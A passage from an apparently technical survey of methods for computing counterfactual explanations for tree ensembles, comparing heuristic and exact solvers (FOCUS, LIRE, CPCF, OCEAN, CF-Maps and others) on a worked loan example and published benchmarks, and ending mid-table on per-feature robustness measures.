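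Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, describe a variant that could fix the failure on P1. It starts from one tree's suggestion and adjusts the input to reduce the number of trees that vote the wrong way. Starting from Tree 1's suggestion of (41, 25), it could lower the debt to 20, which would change Tree 2's vote and give P1's nearest counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer say this seems to work well in practice, but they give no figures. The adjustment uses a gradient-free optimiser such as Nelder–Mead, which rarely succeeded in Virgolin and Fracaros's tests on forests. It might do better here because it starts closer to the boundary between the classes.

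### FOCUS softens the splits

Gradient descent fails on trees because their output is flat between thresholds. Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, get round this by building a smooth copy of the ensemble and following the slope of the copy. In the real tree, an income of 35 goes entirely to the "at most 40" side. In the copy, it goes partly to each side. The share that goes to the upper side of a threshold θ is

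1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x − θ))),

and the rest goes to the lower side. This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the soft tree's output is the weighted average of all its leaves.

The parameter σ sets how sharp the split is. Tree 1, for example, gives P1 an output of −1.5. With income measured in thousands and σ = 0.2, about 27% of P1 goes to the high-income leaf, so the soft output is −0.83 and rises by about 0.10 for each extra thousand of income. With σ = 2, the soft output is −1.4999, which is almost exactly right, but it rises by only 0.0002 per thousand. A sharper copy is therefore more accurate but gives the search less of a slope to follow. A second parameter, τ, controls how close the copy's final choice between classes is to all-or-nothing.

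FOCUS then minimises

(soft probability of the present class) + β · d(x, c),

where β is a weight, and the first term counts only while the real ensemble still gives the present class. Once the real class changes, only the distance remains, and it pulls the candidate back towards the original input. Lucic and colleagues saw this in their experiments: the average distance grew until every input had a counterfactual and then began to shrink. Because the real ensemble settles whether the class has changed, errors in the copy cannot produce a false counterfactual.

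In the soft loan model, raising income or lowering debt improves P1's score. Gradient descent can change both at once, which Feature Tweaking cannot do for P1. Whether gradient descent stops near 0.15 depends on σ, τ, β and the step size.

Lucic and colleagues compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking on four datasets, using three types of model (single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees) and three distance measures. FOCUS had the smaller average distance in 20 of the 36 comparisons and Feature Tweaking in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8. FOCUS did best with distance measures that favour many small changes, because it tends to move many features slightly.

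With range-scaled distance, the picture is less clear. All features in these experiments ran from 0 to 1, so the plain sum of absolute changes is the same thing as range-scaled distance. These are the averages for random forests on that measure:

| Dataset | Feature Tweaking | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.223 | 0.312 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.278 | 0.284 |
| Reoffending | 0.078 | 0.085 |
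| Online shopping | 0.030 | 0.026 |

FOCUS did better on only one of the four. If this is the distance that matters, I would not choose FOCUS over Feature Tweaking to get shorter distances.

FOCUS also found a counterfactual for every input in the paper's experiments, while Feature Tweaking sometimes found none. But Lucic and colleagues chose σ, τ, β and the step size for each setting partly by requiring a counterfactual for every input, so this result is partly due to the tuning. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada later tried the published code on their own datasets and, "despite our best efforts", could not get counterfactuals for all ten inputs per dataset. FOCUS also needs numerical features, and Lucic and colleagues removed the categorical ones from their data.

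### LIRE searches only the cells that contain data

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, LIRE (short for "live region"), searches only the cells that contain at least one row of the dataset. A forest may have billions of cells, but a dataset of 10,000 rows can occupy at most 10,000 of them.

The program prepares once per forest by running each row of the dataset through every tree and recording the leaf it reaches. The overlap of a row's leaves is a box, and the program stores the box's lower and upper edges with the class the forest gives it. To explain a decision, the program finds the point closest to the input in each stored box of the wanted class and returns the closest of these points.

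Suppose the bank's records contain three approved applicants, at (50, 15), (75, 30) and (30, 5). Their boxes are at distances of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30 from P1, so LIRE returns the nearest counterfactual, with income just above 40 and debt at 20. Copying the nearest approved applicant, at (50, 15), would require a much larger change, at a distance of 0.35. If that applicant had never applied, their box would be missing from LIRE's list, and LIRE would return a counterfactual at a distance of 0.25.

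Feature ranges are easy to add, because the program can cut each box down to the permitted values and delete any box that is left empty. LIRE always returns a real counterfactual if at least one permitted box has the desired class.

The table shows Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's results for random forests of 100 fully grown trees, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. The last two columns give distances as multiples of LIRE's.

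| Dataset | Features | LIRE, seconds | Feature Tweaking, seconds | Feature Tweaking, distance | Nearest data row, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.0002 | 8.4 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Climate | 18 | 0.0006 | 7.2 | 1.14 | 2.67 |
| Spam | 57 | 0.006 | 91 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Yeast | 8 | 0.0003 | 15 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Letters | 16 | 0.0009 | 61 | 1.42 | 1.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.2 | 152 | none found | 1.88 |
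| Particle physics | 50 | 0.2 | over 500 | – | 1.42 |
| Swarm behaviour | 2,400 | 0.8 | over 500 | – | 27.0 |

On the yeast data, Feature Tweaking succeeded for only two thirds of the inputs. With 1,000 trees on the swarm data, LIRE took 1.3 seconds. Some of the speed difference probably comes from the public implementation of Feature Tweaking that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada used, but a better implementation would have to be tens of thousands of times faster to match LIRE's speed on the smaller datasets.

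The distances are less decisive. Each figure is an average over ten inputs, with a large spread, so 1.04 and 1.14 are practically ties. On the spam data, Feature Tweaking found counterfactuals at little more than a third of LIRE's distance, so much closer cells existed, but LIRE did not search them because they held no data. An exact solver also found counterfactuals at less than half of LIRE's distance on the breast cancer and climate data.

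LIRE misses more of the space as a forest gains trees. Each new tree cuts the space into more cells, but the number of occupied cells can't exceed the number of rows. In a typical forest, nearly every row is alone in a small cell, and LIRE skips almost all of the space between those cells. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada checked every cell in forests of up to about ten trees, and found that LIRE's distances were close to the best ones at first but got further from them as they added trees.

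The LIRE paper argues that ignoring empty cells also steers the search towards realistic inputs, since a cell may be empty because no such input exists. In one of the paper's examples with handwritten digits, LIRE turns a 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke, while a closer counterfactual from an empty cell does not look realistic. In effect, LIRE treats a cell as possible if it contains a data point and as impossible otherwise.

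This test is rough in both directions. A single applicant with an income of 75 and a debt of 30 makes the whole cell with income above 60 and debt above 20 count as realistic, including an income of 61 with a debt of 50. Many other cells are empty only because the dataset is small. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants loan advice may be glad that LIRE avoids strange combinations, but an engineer looking for weak points would want to know about a nearby cell where the decision flips, even if no past applicant was in it.

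### Branch and bound also checks the empty cells

*Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2026) presents a method for forests that may abstain. It also searches the empty cells, but skips those that are too far away to matter. Each tree in such a forest gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the range is wide if the leaf contains few training examples. With the paper's settings, a leaf with 8 approvals and 2 refusals gives a probability of approval between 0.67 and 0.83, while a leaf with a single approval gives one between 0.33 and 1.

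If all trees have equal weight, the forest approves when more than half of them have a range entirely at or above 0.5. It refuses when fewer than half have a range that reaches above 0.5. Otherwise it abstains and a human decides. A person whose case is undecided can receive two counterfactuals, the nearest clear approval and the nearest clear refusal.

The search also works for ordinary forests. It starts with any counterfactual that a fast method can find and uses its distance as an upper limit. For P1, changing income alone gives a limit of 0.25. The search then checks each feature separately and removes any interval whose distance alone exceeds the limit. Debt up to 10 is at a distance of 0.30, so this step removes three of the nine cells at once.

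Next, the program goes through the remaining intervals one feature at a time, closest first, and adds up the distance as it goes:

- With income at most 40, neither remaining debt interval gives an approval.
- With income between 40 and 60, a debt above 20 still means a refusal. A debt between 10 and 20 gives an approval at 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which becomes the new limit.
- Income above 60 already costs 0.25, so the program skips all the cells there.

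The search finds the nearest counterfactual after checking four of the nine cells. This technique, called branch and bound, can safely skip cells because adding another feature can never reduce the distance. If the search runs to the end, it finds the nearest permitted counterfactual.

The guarantee is weaker if the user also asks for plausible results. The program can reject a candidate that looks like an outlier, using a score that compares the density of the data around the candidate with the density around its neighbours. But it tests only the point in each cell that is closest to the input, so it may miss a point further inside the cell that would have passed.

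In the worst case, the number of cells to check still grows exponentially with the number of features, but Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that this is manageable for forests of 100 fully grown trees. On ten datasets with 5 to 57 features, the average time per counterfactual was between 0.6 and 5.7 seconds. LIRE took less than 0.01 seconds on all of them. Putting the most important features last helps the program find a good limit early, and on one dataset this cut the time by 90%.

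The slower search found much closer counterfactuals than LIRE, whose distances were between 1.5 and 44 times as large when absolute changes were divided by each feature's spread. The very high ratios arise partly because Zhang and colleagues explained only abstentions. These inputs tend to lie close to a boundary, so the best distance is often tiny and even a small increase produces a large ratio.

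LIRE's counterfactuals were only slightly more realistic in return. Between 91% and almost 100% of them passed the outlier test, depending on the dataset, compared with 89% to 98% for branch and bound. The difference was never more than five percentage points. This weakens the case for using LIRE to get realistic counterfactuals, at least by this test, but its speed is still a strong reason to use it.

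In the same comparison, a much simpler method found counterfactuals whose average distances were only 3% to 41% larger than those of the full search. It changes only one feature, and falls back on another heuristic if no single feature is enough. So for these borderline inputs, changing one feature was usually enough to flip the decision, and the change needed was almost as small as with the best combination of features.

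### Merging the trees near the input

Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 method by Fernández and colleagues that returns sets of counterfactuals. It merges the forest into a single tree that makes the same predictions as the forest around the input, and reads the sets off that tree. For P1, a set could be "income above 40 and debt at most 20", since the bank approves every application that meets both conditions. A set is more useful than a single point to someone who can't hit the suggested values exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the merging can be slow for large forests and for inputs far from the boundary.

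The table below compares the methods. The times come from different computers and datasets, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | all paths and leaf classes | any result is a counterfactual, but it may find none; nearest only for a single tree, up to ε | 7 to 152 seconds with 100 trees; over 500 on the largest datasets |
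| FOCUS | thresholds, leaf outputs, numerical features and four tuned settings | no guarantee of finding a counterfactual or the nearest one | no times given; 1,000 gradient steps |
| LIRE | the leaf boxes and a dataset | a counterfactual whenever a permitted box has the wanted class; nearest only among cells with data | under 0.01 seconds on small datasets; 1.3 with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features |
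| Counterfactual sets (Fernández and colleagues) | the full structure of the trees | sets read from a tree that matches the forest near the input | slow for large forests or distant boundaries |
| Branch and bound | all thresholds and leaf outputs, plus a first counterfactual | nearest permitted counterfactual if it finishes and the outlier test is off | 0.6 to 5.7 seconds with 100 trees |

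## How can the nearest counterfactual be computed exactly, and how far off are the heuristics?

An exact method must find the nearest counterfactual and prove that no closer one exists. For P1, checking all nine cells of the loan model provided that proof. Checking every cell is impossible with hundreds of trees, so an exact method must rule out most cells without checking them individually.

### Why combining trees makes the search hard

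Artelt and Hammer explain that, for a single tree, comparing the leaves of the wanted class one by one is enough to find the nearest counterfactual. In an ensemble, the trees test the same features, so choosing a leaf in one tree limits the choice in the others. The hard part is finding leaves that a single input can reach and whose combined outputs give the wanted class.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to satisfy every clause at once. The proof turns any such puzzle into a tree ensemble:

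- Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
- Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The tree gives 1 if the clause holds, and minus the total number of clauses if it fails.
- The ensemble adds up the trees.

With 13 clauses, the sum is 13 if they all hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. The sum is therefore positive only for inputs that solve the puzzle, and a program that could quickly find such an input for every ensemble could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody knows how to do that, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible. Because the proof doesn't involve distance, it shows that finding any input with the wanted class is hard, even if it doesn't have to be the nearest one.

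This result covers the worst case, and trained forests may be easier than ensembles built from puzzles. Kantchelian and colleagues found the nearest counterfactuals for 100 images of handwritten digits under an ordinary boosted model of 1,000 trees. They then trained a second boosted model to resist small changes to its input, and the same solver had not finished on that model after a day.

The number of features also matters a lot. *An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability* (Blanchart, 2021) shows that an ensemble with N leaves and D features divides the space into at most (2N − 1)^D boxes. For the loan model, with 7 leaves and 2 features, this bound is 169, but only nine boxes exist. For 100 trees of depth 5 and ten features, it is about 10^38. Real forests stay well below the bound, but because D is the exponent, listing all the boxes can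 work with a few features and fail with fifty.

### CPCF describes the problem to a solver

Most exact methods describe the forest and the distance in a form that a general-purpose solver accepts, then use the solver to find the nearest counterfactual. CPCF, by Khouna and colleagues, uses constraint programming, in which the description consists of variables, their possible values and rules that link them. CPCF's description has five parts.

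For each numerical feature f, a whole number q_f identifies the interval between thresholds that contains the counterfactual's value. With k thresholds, q_f runs from 0 (below the lowest) to k (above the highest). The interval is enough because the forest treats all values in it alike. Binary and categorical features keep their own values.

**Leaves.** A variable z_{t,ℓ} is 1 if the counterfactual reaches leaf ℓ of tree t, and 0 otherwise. Every tree must have exactly one selected leaf:

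Σ_ℓ z_{t,ℓ} = 1 for each tree t.

**Links between leaves and intervals.** A selected leaf forces the features to meet the conditions on its path. If the path requires feature f to be at most its m-th threshold, then

z_{t,ℓ} = 1 ⇒ q_f ≤ m − 1,

and if the path requires a value above that threshold, then z_{t,ℓ} = 1 ⇒ q_f ≥ m.

**Class scores.** If p_{t,ℓ,y} is what leaf ℓ of tree t gives to class y, the earlier formula for the score of class y becomes

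s_y = b_y + Σ_t Σ_ℓ wₜ p_{t,ℓ,y} z_{t,ℓ}.

The wanted class y* must beat every other class by a small margin ε, so s_{y*} ≥ s_y + ε.

**Costs.** Each interval has a cost δ_f(q_f). This is 0 for the interval that contains the original value, and otherwise the gap between the original value and the interval's nearer edge. The solver minimises

Σ_f α_f δ_f(q_f),

where α_f is a weight for feature f. Setting α_f to 1/R_f gives the range-scaled distance.

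The loan model needs two interval numbers and seven leaf variables, here named A to G:

| Tree | Leaf | What it requires | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | income interval 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | B | income interval 1 or 2 | +1 |
| 2 | C | debt interval 0 or 1 | +1 |
| 2 | D | debt interval 2 | −1 |
| 3 | E | income interval 2 | +1 |
| 3 | F | income interval 0 or 1, debt interval 0 | +1 |
| 3 | G | income interval 0 or 1, debt interval 1 or 2 | −1 |

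The score rule is −1.5A + B + C − D + E + F − G > 0. The distances from P1 to the three income intervals are 0, 0.05 and 0.25, and the distances to the three debt intervals are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.

The solver can now remove impossible values one after another, which is called propagation. Suppose it has already found that P1 can get the loan with an income just above 60, at a cost of 0.25, and is looking for something cheaper:

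1. Income interval 2 costs 0.25 and debt interval 0 costs 0.30, so neither can be part of a cheaper answer.
2. Without them, leaves E and F are impossible. Tree 3 must use leaf G, which gives −1.
3. The other two trees must now add up to more than 1, which they can only do if both approve. That means leaves B and C.
4. Leaf B requires income interval 1, and leaf C requires debt interval 1. The cost is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

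If the solver then looks for an answer below 0.15, the same steps lead to the same two intervals, which can't give one. This contradiction proves that 0.15 is the minimum. In a real forest, propagation usually stops before every variable is fixed. The solver then guesses a value, propagates again, and undoes the guess if it leads to a contradiction.

Feature ranges are easy to add because the program just deletes the intervals a person can't reach. Using a different distance only changes the list of penalties.

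### Three other ways to encode it

MACE (Karimi et al., 2020) uses a logic solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, and repeats the check at different distances. For P1, a counterfactual exists within 0.20 but not within 0.10, so the nearest one lies between those distances. Further checks narrow this range, so MACE finds the nearest distance only to a precision the user chooses.

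OCEAN (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021, *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*) uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which all constraints are linear equations or inequalities and some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, so an applicant might go half left and half right at a split. This easier problem gives a lower limit on the true distance. The solver then fixes variables step by step and uses these limits to discard choices that cannot lead to a closer counterfactual than the best one found so far, a method called branch and bound.

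Kantchelian and colleagues had already used this approach, with a yes-or-no variable for every distinct threshold. OCEAN uses one for each level of each tree, which records whether the input goes left or right at that level. A forest of 100 trees of depth 5 therefore needs 500 branch variables, however many thresholds it has. Equations that send one unit of flow from the top of each tree to a leaf determine the rest of the path. On an adult income dataset, OCEAN's constraints had 18,330 non-zero terms, compared with 163,605 in an earlier mixed-integer formulation.

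MaxSAT, the basis of a 2025 method by Raevskaya and Lehtonen, uses only true-or-false variables. Some rules are hard and must hold, such as "each tree has one selected leaf". Others are soft, and breaking them costs something. P1 has four soft rules:

| Soft rule | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|
| income stays at or below 40 | 0.05 |
| income stays at or below 60 | 0.20 |
| debt stays above 20 | 0.10 |
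| debt stays above 10 | 0.20 |

Raising the income past 60 breaks the first two rules, which gives the correct total penalty of 0.25. The nearest counterfactual breaks the first and third, for a total of 0.15.

This suits hard voting, where the solver only has to count votes. Soft voting is harder because the solver has to add decimal scores using only true and false values. Raevskaya and Lehtonen's version did not cover soft voting, so Khouna and colleagues added an extension that converts the scores into large whole numbers and then into logical rules. The *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* documentation page for ocean-py, a public Python library, lists both kinds of voting, but the only distance available is the sum of absolute changes.

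### Which solver is fastest?

Khouna and colleagues compared all four methods on ten datasets, using hard-voting random forests, soft-voting random forests, and XGBoost. By default, each model had 100 trees of depth 5. For each configuration, they trained five models with different random seeds and explained 50 inputs per model, for a total of 250 searches. They stopped any search after 900 seconds.

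MaxSAT was the fastest on random forests with hard voting but did badly with soft voting, where its rules become very large. CPCF was the fastest on soft-voting forests and XGBoost. OCEAN was close to CPCF in solver time alone, which excludes the time needed to set up the problem. MACE can't handle XGBoost and was far behind on random forests. Khouna and colleagues also varied the number of trees, their depth and the distance, and recorded the fastest method for each configuration, once by total time and once by solver time. MACE was the fastest in only one of these 3,380 comparisons.

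With the default settings, CPCF and OCEAN both finished more than 99% of the searches. For soft-voting forests, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 62 seconds. Parmentier and Vidal reported 0.5 to 3 seconds for OCEAN on forests of the same size. Their times were shorter partly because earlier papers typically left out setup time. Khouna and colleagues also set OCEAN's solver to a stricter numerical precision.

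The team that developed CPCF ran this comparison, which is usually a reason for some caution. But Vidal, a member of that team, also helped create OCEAN, so they had little reason to make OCEAN look bad. A more practical limit is that none of the trees had more than eight levels, while scikit-learn's random forests grow trees to full depth by default.

If time runs out, CPCF and OCEAN can still return the best counterfactual found so far, along with a lower bound on the nearest distance, so the user knows how much closer a better one could be. CPCF usually found good counterfactuals earlier than OCEAN. The MaxSAT version returns nothing until it has finished.

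### Plausible counterfactuals with an isolation forest

A forest assigns a class to every input, including combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Its decisions on these combinations are fairly arbitrary, and the nearest counterfactual may be one of them. Parmentier and Vidal use an isolation forest, a common outlier detector, to keep the search away from them.

An isolation forest consists of trees that split the data at random. An unusual point is soon alone in its branch, while a typical point has many neighbours and takes more splits to separate. A short average path therefore means that the point is an outlier. If m training examples remain together in a leaf, the method estimates how many more splits would separate them and adds

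c(m) = 2 ln(m − 1) + 2γ − 2(m − 1)/m, for m > 2,

to the depth of the leaf, where γ ≈ 0.577. A leaf at depth 4 with ten examples thus counts as a path of about 7.7.

Since the detector is also made of trees, the solver can treat it like the original forest, with one selected leaf per tree and the same links to the intervals. An added constraint requires the average path length to reach a minimum. In both papers, the detector is trained only on examples of the desired class, and the minimum is set so that 10% of those examples count as outliers.

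This is more thorough than Zhang and colleagues' branch and bound, which tests only the closest point in each cell. Adding the detector's thresholds to those of the forest makes the cells smaller and gives every point in a cell the same outlier score, so the solver can't miss a plausible point further inside.

The table shows Khouna and colleagues' results for soft-voting forests. The times are medians in seconds.

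| Dataset | Plausible without the rule (CPCF) | CPCF, without rule | CPCF, with rule | OCEAN, without rule | OCEAN, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 96% | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 27.0 |
| Student performance | 90% | 1.4 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 25.8 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 82% | 2.0 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 48.4 |
| Online news | 82% | 6.3 | 21.6 | 41.9 | 132.5 |
| Phishing | 80% | 2.1 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 28.0 |
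| Credit card default | 70% | 3.1 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 39.9 |
| German credit | 68% | 3.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 50.7 |
| Spam | 50% | 11.6 | 43.4 | 61.9 | 106.7 |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 38.0 |
| Wheat seeds | 18% | 1.6 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 78.5 |

The rule lets the solver return only plausible counterfactuals, so every one it returned was plausible. CPCF took 2 to 11 times as long.

Without the rule, the share of nearest counterfactuals that are plausible depends on more than the dataset. In Parmentier and Vidal's experiment, none were plausible for credit card default and all were for spam. They used a slightly different test and explained only 20 inputs per dataset, all from the same class.

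Requiring plausibility can also make the nearest counterfactual much further away. In the same experiment, it raised the average distance for credit card default from 0.03 to 0.56. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is no real loss, since an implausible target doesn't help anyone. That seems right for loan advice, but an engineer testing the model would still want to know about the closer point, as with LIRE's empty cells.

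### Searching the boxes directly

Blanchart's exact method builds boxes one feature at a time, without a general-purpose solver, and keeps track of which leaves are still possible. If it starts with income in the loan model, it never has to cut debt at 10 for incomes above 60, so it builds eight boxes instead of nine. In a large forest, it avoids many more cuts.

The method also uses branch and bound to avoid building every box. A quick search outwards from the input sets the first distance limit. The method drops boxes beyond the current limit, and any unfinished box in which none of the remaining leaves favours the wanted class. If some features must stay fixed, it first removes all leaves that don't match their values.

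Blanchart's method and the solvers start again for every input. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues do most of the work once per model. Their program, CF-Maps, divides the whole input space into boxes with a constant class, merging cells where it can. The six cells where the bank approves, for instance, fit into three boxes:

| Box | Distance from P1 |
|---|---|
| debt up to 10, any income | 0.30 |
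| debt 10 to 20, income above 40 | 0.15 |
| debt above 20, income above 60 | 0.25 |

The program stores the boxes of each class in a search tree, which groups nearby boxes inside larger ones, so it can skip a whole group that is too far away. On a diabetes dataset, the search tree had about 4.5 million nodes, but a search visited only 711 of them on average.

These are the times for random forests of 100 trees of depth 5:

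| Dataset | CF-Maps, preparation | CF-Maps, 1,000 searches | OCEAN, 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 10 minutes |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.9 s | 18 s | 21 minutes |
| Wheat seeds | 2 minutes | 8.5 s | 84 minutes |
| Diabetes | 8 minutes | 32 s | 12 hours |
| Breast cancer | 9 minutes | 45 s | 19 minutes |

At these speeds, CF-Maps makes up its preparation time after about 11 searches on the diabetes data and about 500 on the breast cancer data. A bank that explains thousands of decisions would benefit, as would an engineer who wants distances for a whole test set. The speed advantage would probably be smaller against CPCF, but Khouna and colleagues did not compare the two.

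Preparation gets slower as the forest grows, and it took almost two hours with 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data. A second version stops after a million boxes and leaves the rest of the space unresolved. If the nearest finished box with the wanted class is at least as close as the nearest unresolved region, that box must contain the nearest counterfactual. Otherwise, the distance to the unresolved region is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. This version cut preparation to three minutes, and the program still proved that every answer in the tests was the nearest one.

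However, all five datasets have at most ten features. The spam data has 57 numerical features and could produce far more boxes, so a solver such as CPCF may still be the better choice there.

### How far do the heuristics overshoot?

Parmentier and Vidal measured how far heuristic counterfactuals overshoot the nearest possible distance. The largest overshoots came from Feature Tweaking, which tries the leaves of one tree at a time. On forests of 100 trees of depth 5, its distances were 31.7 times the minimum on the online news data, 15.9 times on adult income, 10.2 on credit card default, 4.8 on German credit, 4.5 on reoffending and 1.4 on phishing. It found no counterfactuals on the spam and student data.

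A factor of 31.7 may matter less to the person concerned than its size suggests because, as with LIRE's very high ratios on borderline inputs, the best distances were tiny. In another of Parmentier and Vidal's experiments, the average cost of the nearest counterfactual on the news data was only about 0.01.

*Counterfactual Maps* covers more heuristics and 1,000 inputs per forest. EECE, a 2025 method, combines an improved version of Feature Tweaking with LIRE's cells. The table shows the average overshoot for 100 trees of depth 5, with the share of failed searches in brackets; LIRE and EECE never failed.

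| Dataset | Feature Tweaking | LIRE | DiCE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.6 (93%) | 2.3 | 2.8 (2%) | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | 1.0 (41%) | 1.1 | 1.0 (15%) | 1.0 |
| Credit risk | 1.0 (63%) | 1.3 | 1.3 (17%) | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | 3.2 (79%) | 2.4 | 4.4 (1%) | 1.1 |
| Wheat seeds | 1.9 (79%) | 3.4 | 4.8 (1%) | 2.3 |

The overshoot is small on the reoffending and credit risk data, probably because all their features were binary or categorical in this experiment. Such a feature either changes or stays the same, so a heuristic can't move it too far.

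Feature Tweaking looks better here than it is, because the overshoot includes only successful searches. On the breast cancer data, its overshoot fell from 2.4 to 1.6 as the forest grew from 5 to 100 trees, but its failures rose from 69% to 93%. The overshoot may have fallen only because the method stopped finding the more difficult counterfactuals. EECE is the best of these heuristics overall, and on the diabetes data it comes within about 10% of the nearest distance.

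### Why uneven overshoot is unfair

If a heuristic doubled everyone's distance, people would all get advice that is too demanding, but at least one could still compare them. In practice, the overshoot varies from person to person. Khouna and colleagues list counterfactuals for four samples from the breast cancer data, whose features are scores from 1 to 10. Adding up the changes gives these distances:

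| Sample | Nearest | LIRE | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 2.2 |

Sample 2 needs only one step on one score, but LIRE changes four scores. In the loan example, Feature Tweaking likewise overshoots for P1, though not for P2 or P3. P1 might give up on a loan they could have obtained. Someone for whom the search fails is even worse off, because they may conclude that nothing they do would help.

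A heuristic's overshoot could also be unfair to some groups. If it is larger for women than for men, women get more demanding advice even if the model treats both the same. Anyone who audits the model by comparing the groups' average distances would then wrongly blame the model. The published overshoots are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether this happens in practice. Exact distances rule it out, because any difference between groups must then come from the model, the data or the chosen distance.

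Exact methods can still give two people in the same position different advice, because more than one counterfactual can be at the minimum distance. For sample 1 in the table, OCEAN changes five scores and CF-Maps changes four, and both sets of changes add up to 8. Parmentier and Vidal call optimal counterfactuals "deterministic", but that is true only of their distance.

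## How is a robustness score for each feature calculated?

Sharma and colleagues designed CERTIFAI partly to measure robustness. If a model's counterfactuals tend to be far from its inputs, small changes rarely flip its decisions, which makes it hard to fool. Their robustness score, CERScore, is the average distance between an input x and the counterfactual c* that the search finds for it:

CERScore(model) = E_x[d(x, c*)],

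where E_x means the average over inputs. A higher score means a more robust model. The distances from P1, P2 and P3 to their nearest counterfactuals are 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05, so the loan model's CERScore for these three applicants is 0.093.

It is hard to compare this number between datasets, because the inputs in one dataset may simply be further apart than those in another. Sharma and colleagues therefore also define a normalised score, which divides by the average distance between two inputs of the same class:

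NCERScore(model) = E_x[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

where xᵢ and xⱼ both come from class k. P1, P2 and P3 are at distances of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.37 from each other, or 0.247 on average, so the normalised score is 0.093 / 0.247 = 0.38. These applicants are a bit more than a third as far from an approval as they are from each other. The normalised score can exceed 1.

Both scores rate the model as a whole, so a score of 0.093 for the loan model doesn't show whether income or debt is the weak point. There is no agreed way to break the score down by feature. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) point out in *CID* that measures of feature importance have no definitive ground truth to check them against, and researchers have therefore proposed many measures. For example, *CID* compares the distributions of two sets of counterfactuals, while *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature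 Importance Values* (2023) assigns a value to each feature that changes within a single counterfactual.

### Four measures for one feature

Four simpler measures cover most of what an engineer would want to know. Of their names, only "change frequency" is in general use.

The **single-feature distance** is the smallest change to feature j alone that changes the class, divided by the width of the feature's full range:

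Dⱼ(x) = min |v − xⱼ| / Rⱼ,

where v runs over the permitted values of feature j that change the class while all other features stay the same. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) defines the same change, without dividing by the range, as a "boundary value". For P1's income, it is the 0.25 needed to pass 60.

The **flip rate** is the share of inputs for which at least one such value exists. It is a simple case of what Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues call "necessity" in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). They search for a set number of different counterfactuals per input, changing only one feature, and calculate what share of that number they find. With one counterfactual per input, this is the flip rate. With eight, a yes-or-no feature can't score above 1/8, because it has only one other value. *A unified framework for evaluating the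 robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses the same score, again averaged over many inputs.

The **change frequency** is the share of counterfactuals in which a feature differs from the original input. Sharma and colleagues use it to measure feature importance. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) generates several counterfactuals per input, calculates the share for each input and then averages the shares over inputs. It also lets the user set a minimum size for changes in continuous features. This is useful with an evolutionary search, which might needlessly change a debt from 25 to 24.9.

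Larger unnecessary changes can also distort the change frequency. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this frequency counts essential changes and changes that had no effect equally. If a search returns (61, 20) for P1, debt counts as changed, although the higher income alone would have been enough.

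Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), in *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, avoid this by returning each feature of the counterfactual to its original value in turn and counting the feature only if the class changes back. For (61, 20), they would count income but not debt. This check is unnecessary for nearest counterfactuals without a plausibility rule, because undoing a useless change would give a closer counterfactual.

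Alfeo and colleagues describe their score as the frequency with which changing a feature "in isolation" changes the class, but a feature counts when restoring its original value in the counterfactual brings back the original class. P1's nearest counterfactual is (41, 20) in whole units. Restoring either the original income or the original debt leads to a refusal, so both features count, even though changing only one of them would not have changed P1's class.

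The **freezing cost** is the rise in the distance to the nearest counterfactual when one feature may not change. The idea comes from a fairness test by Sharma and colleagues. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and ran the search twice for each, once with race or gender muted and once with it free to change. They report the fitness, which is 1 divided by the distance, for three of them:

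| Person | Feature | Fitness, muted | Fitness, free | Distance, muted | Distance, free | Freezing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
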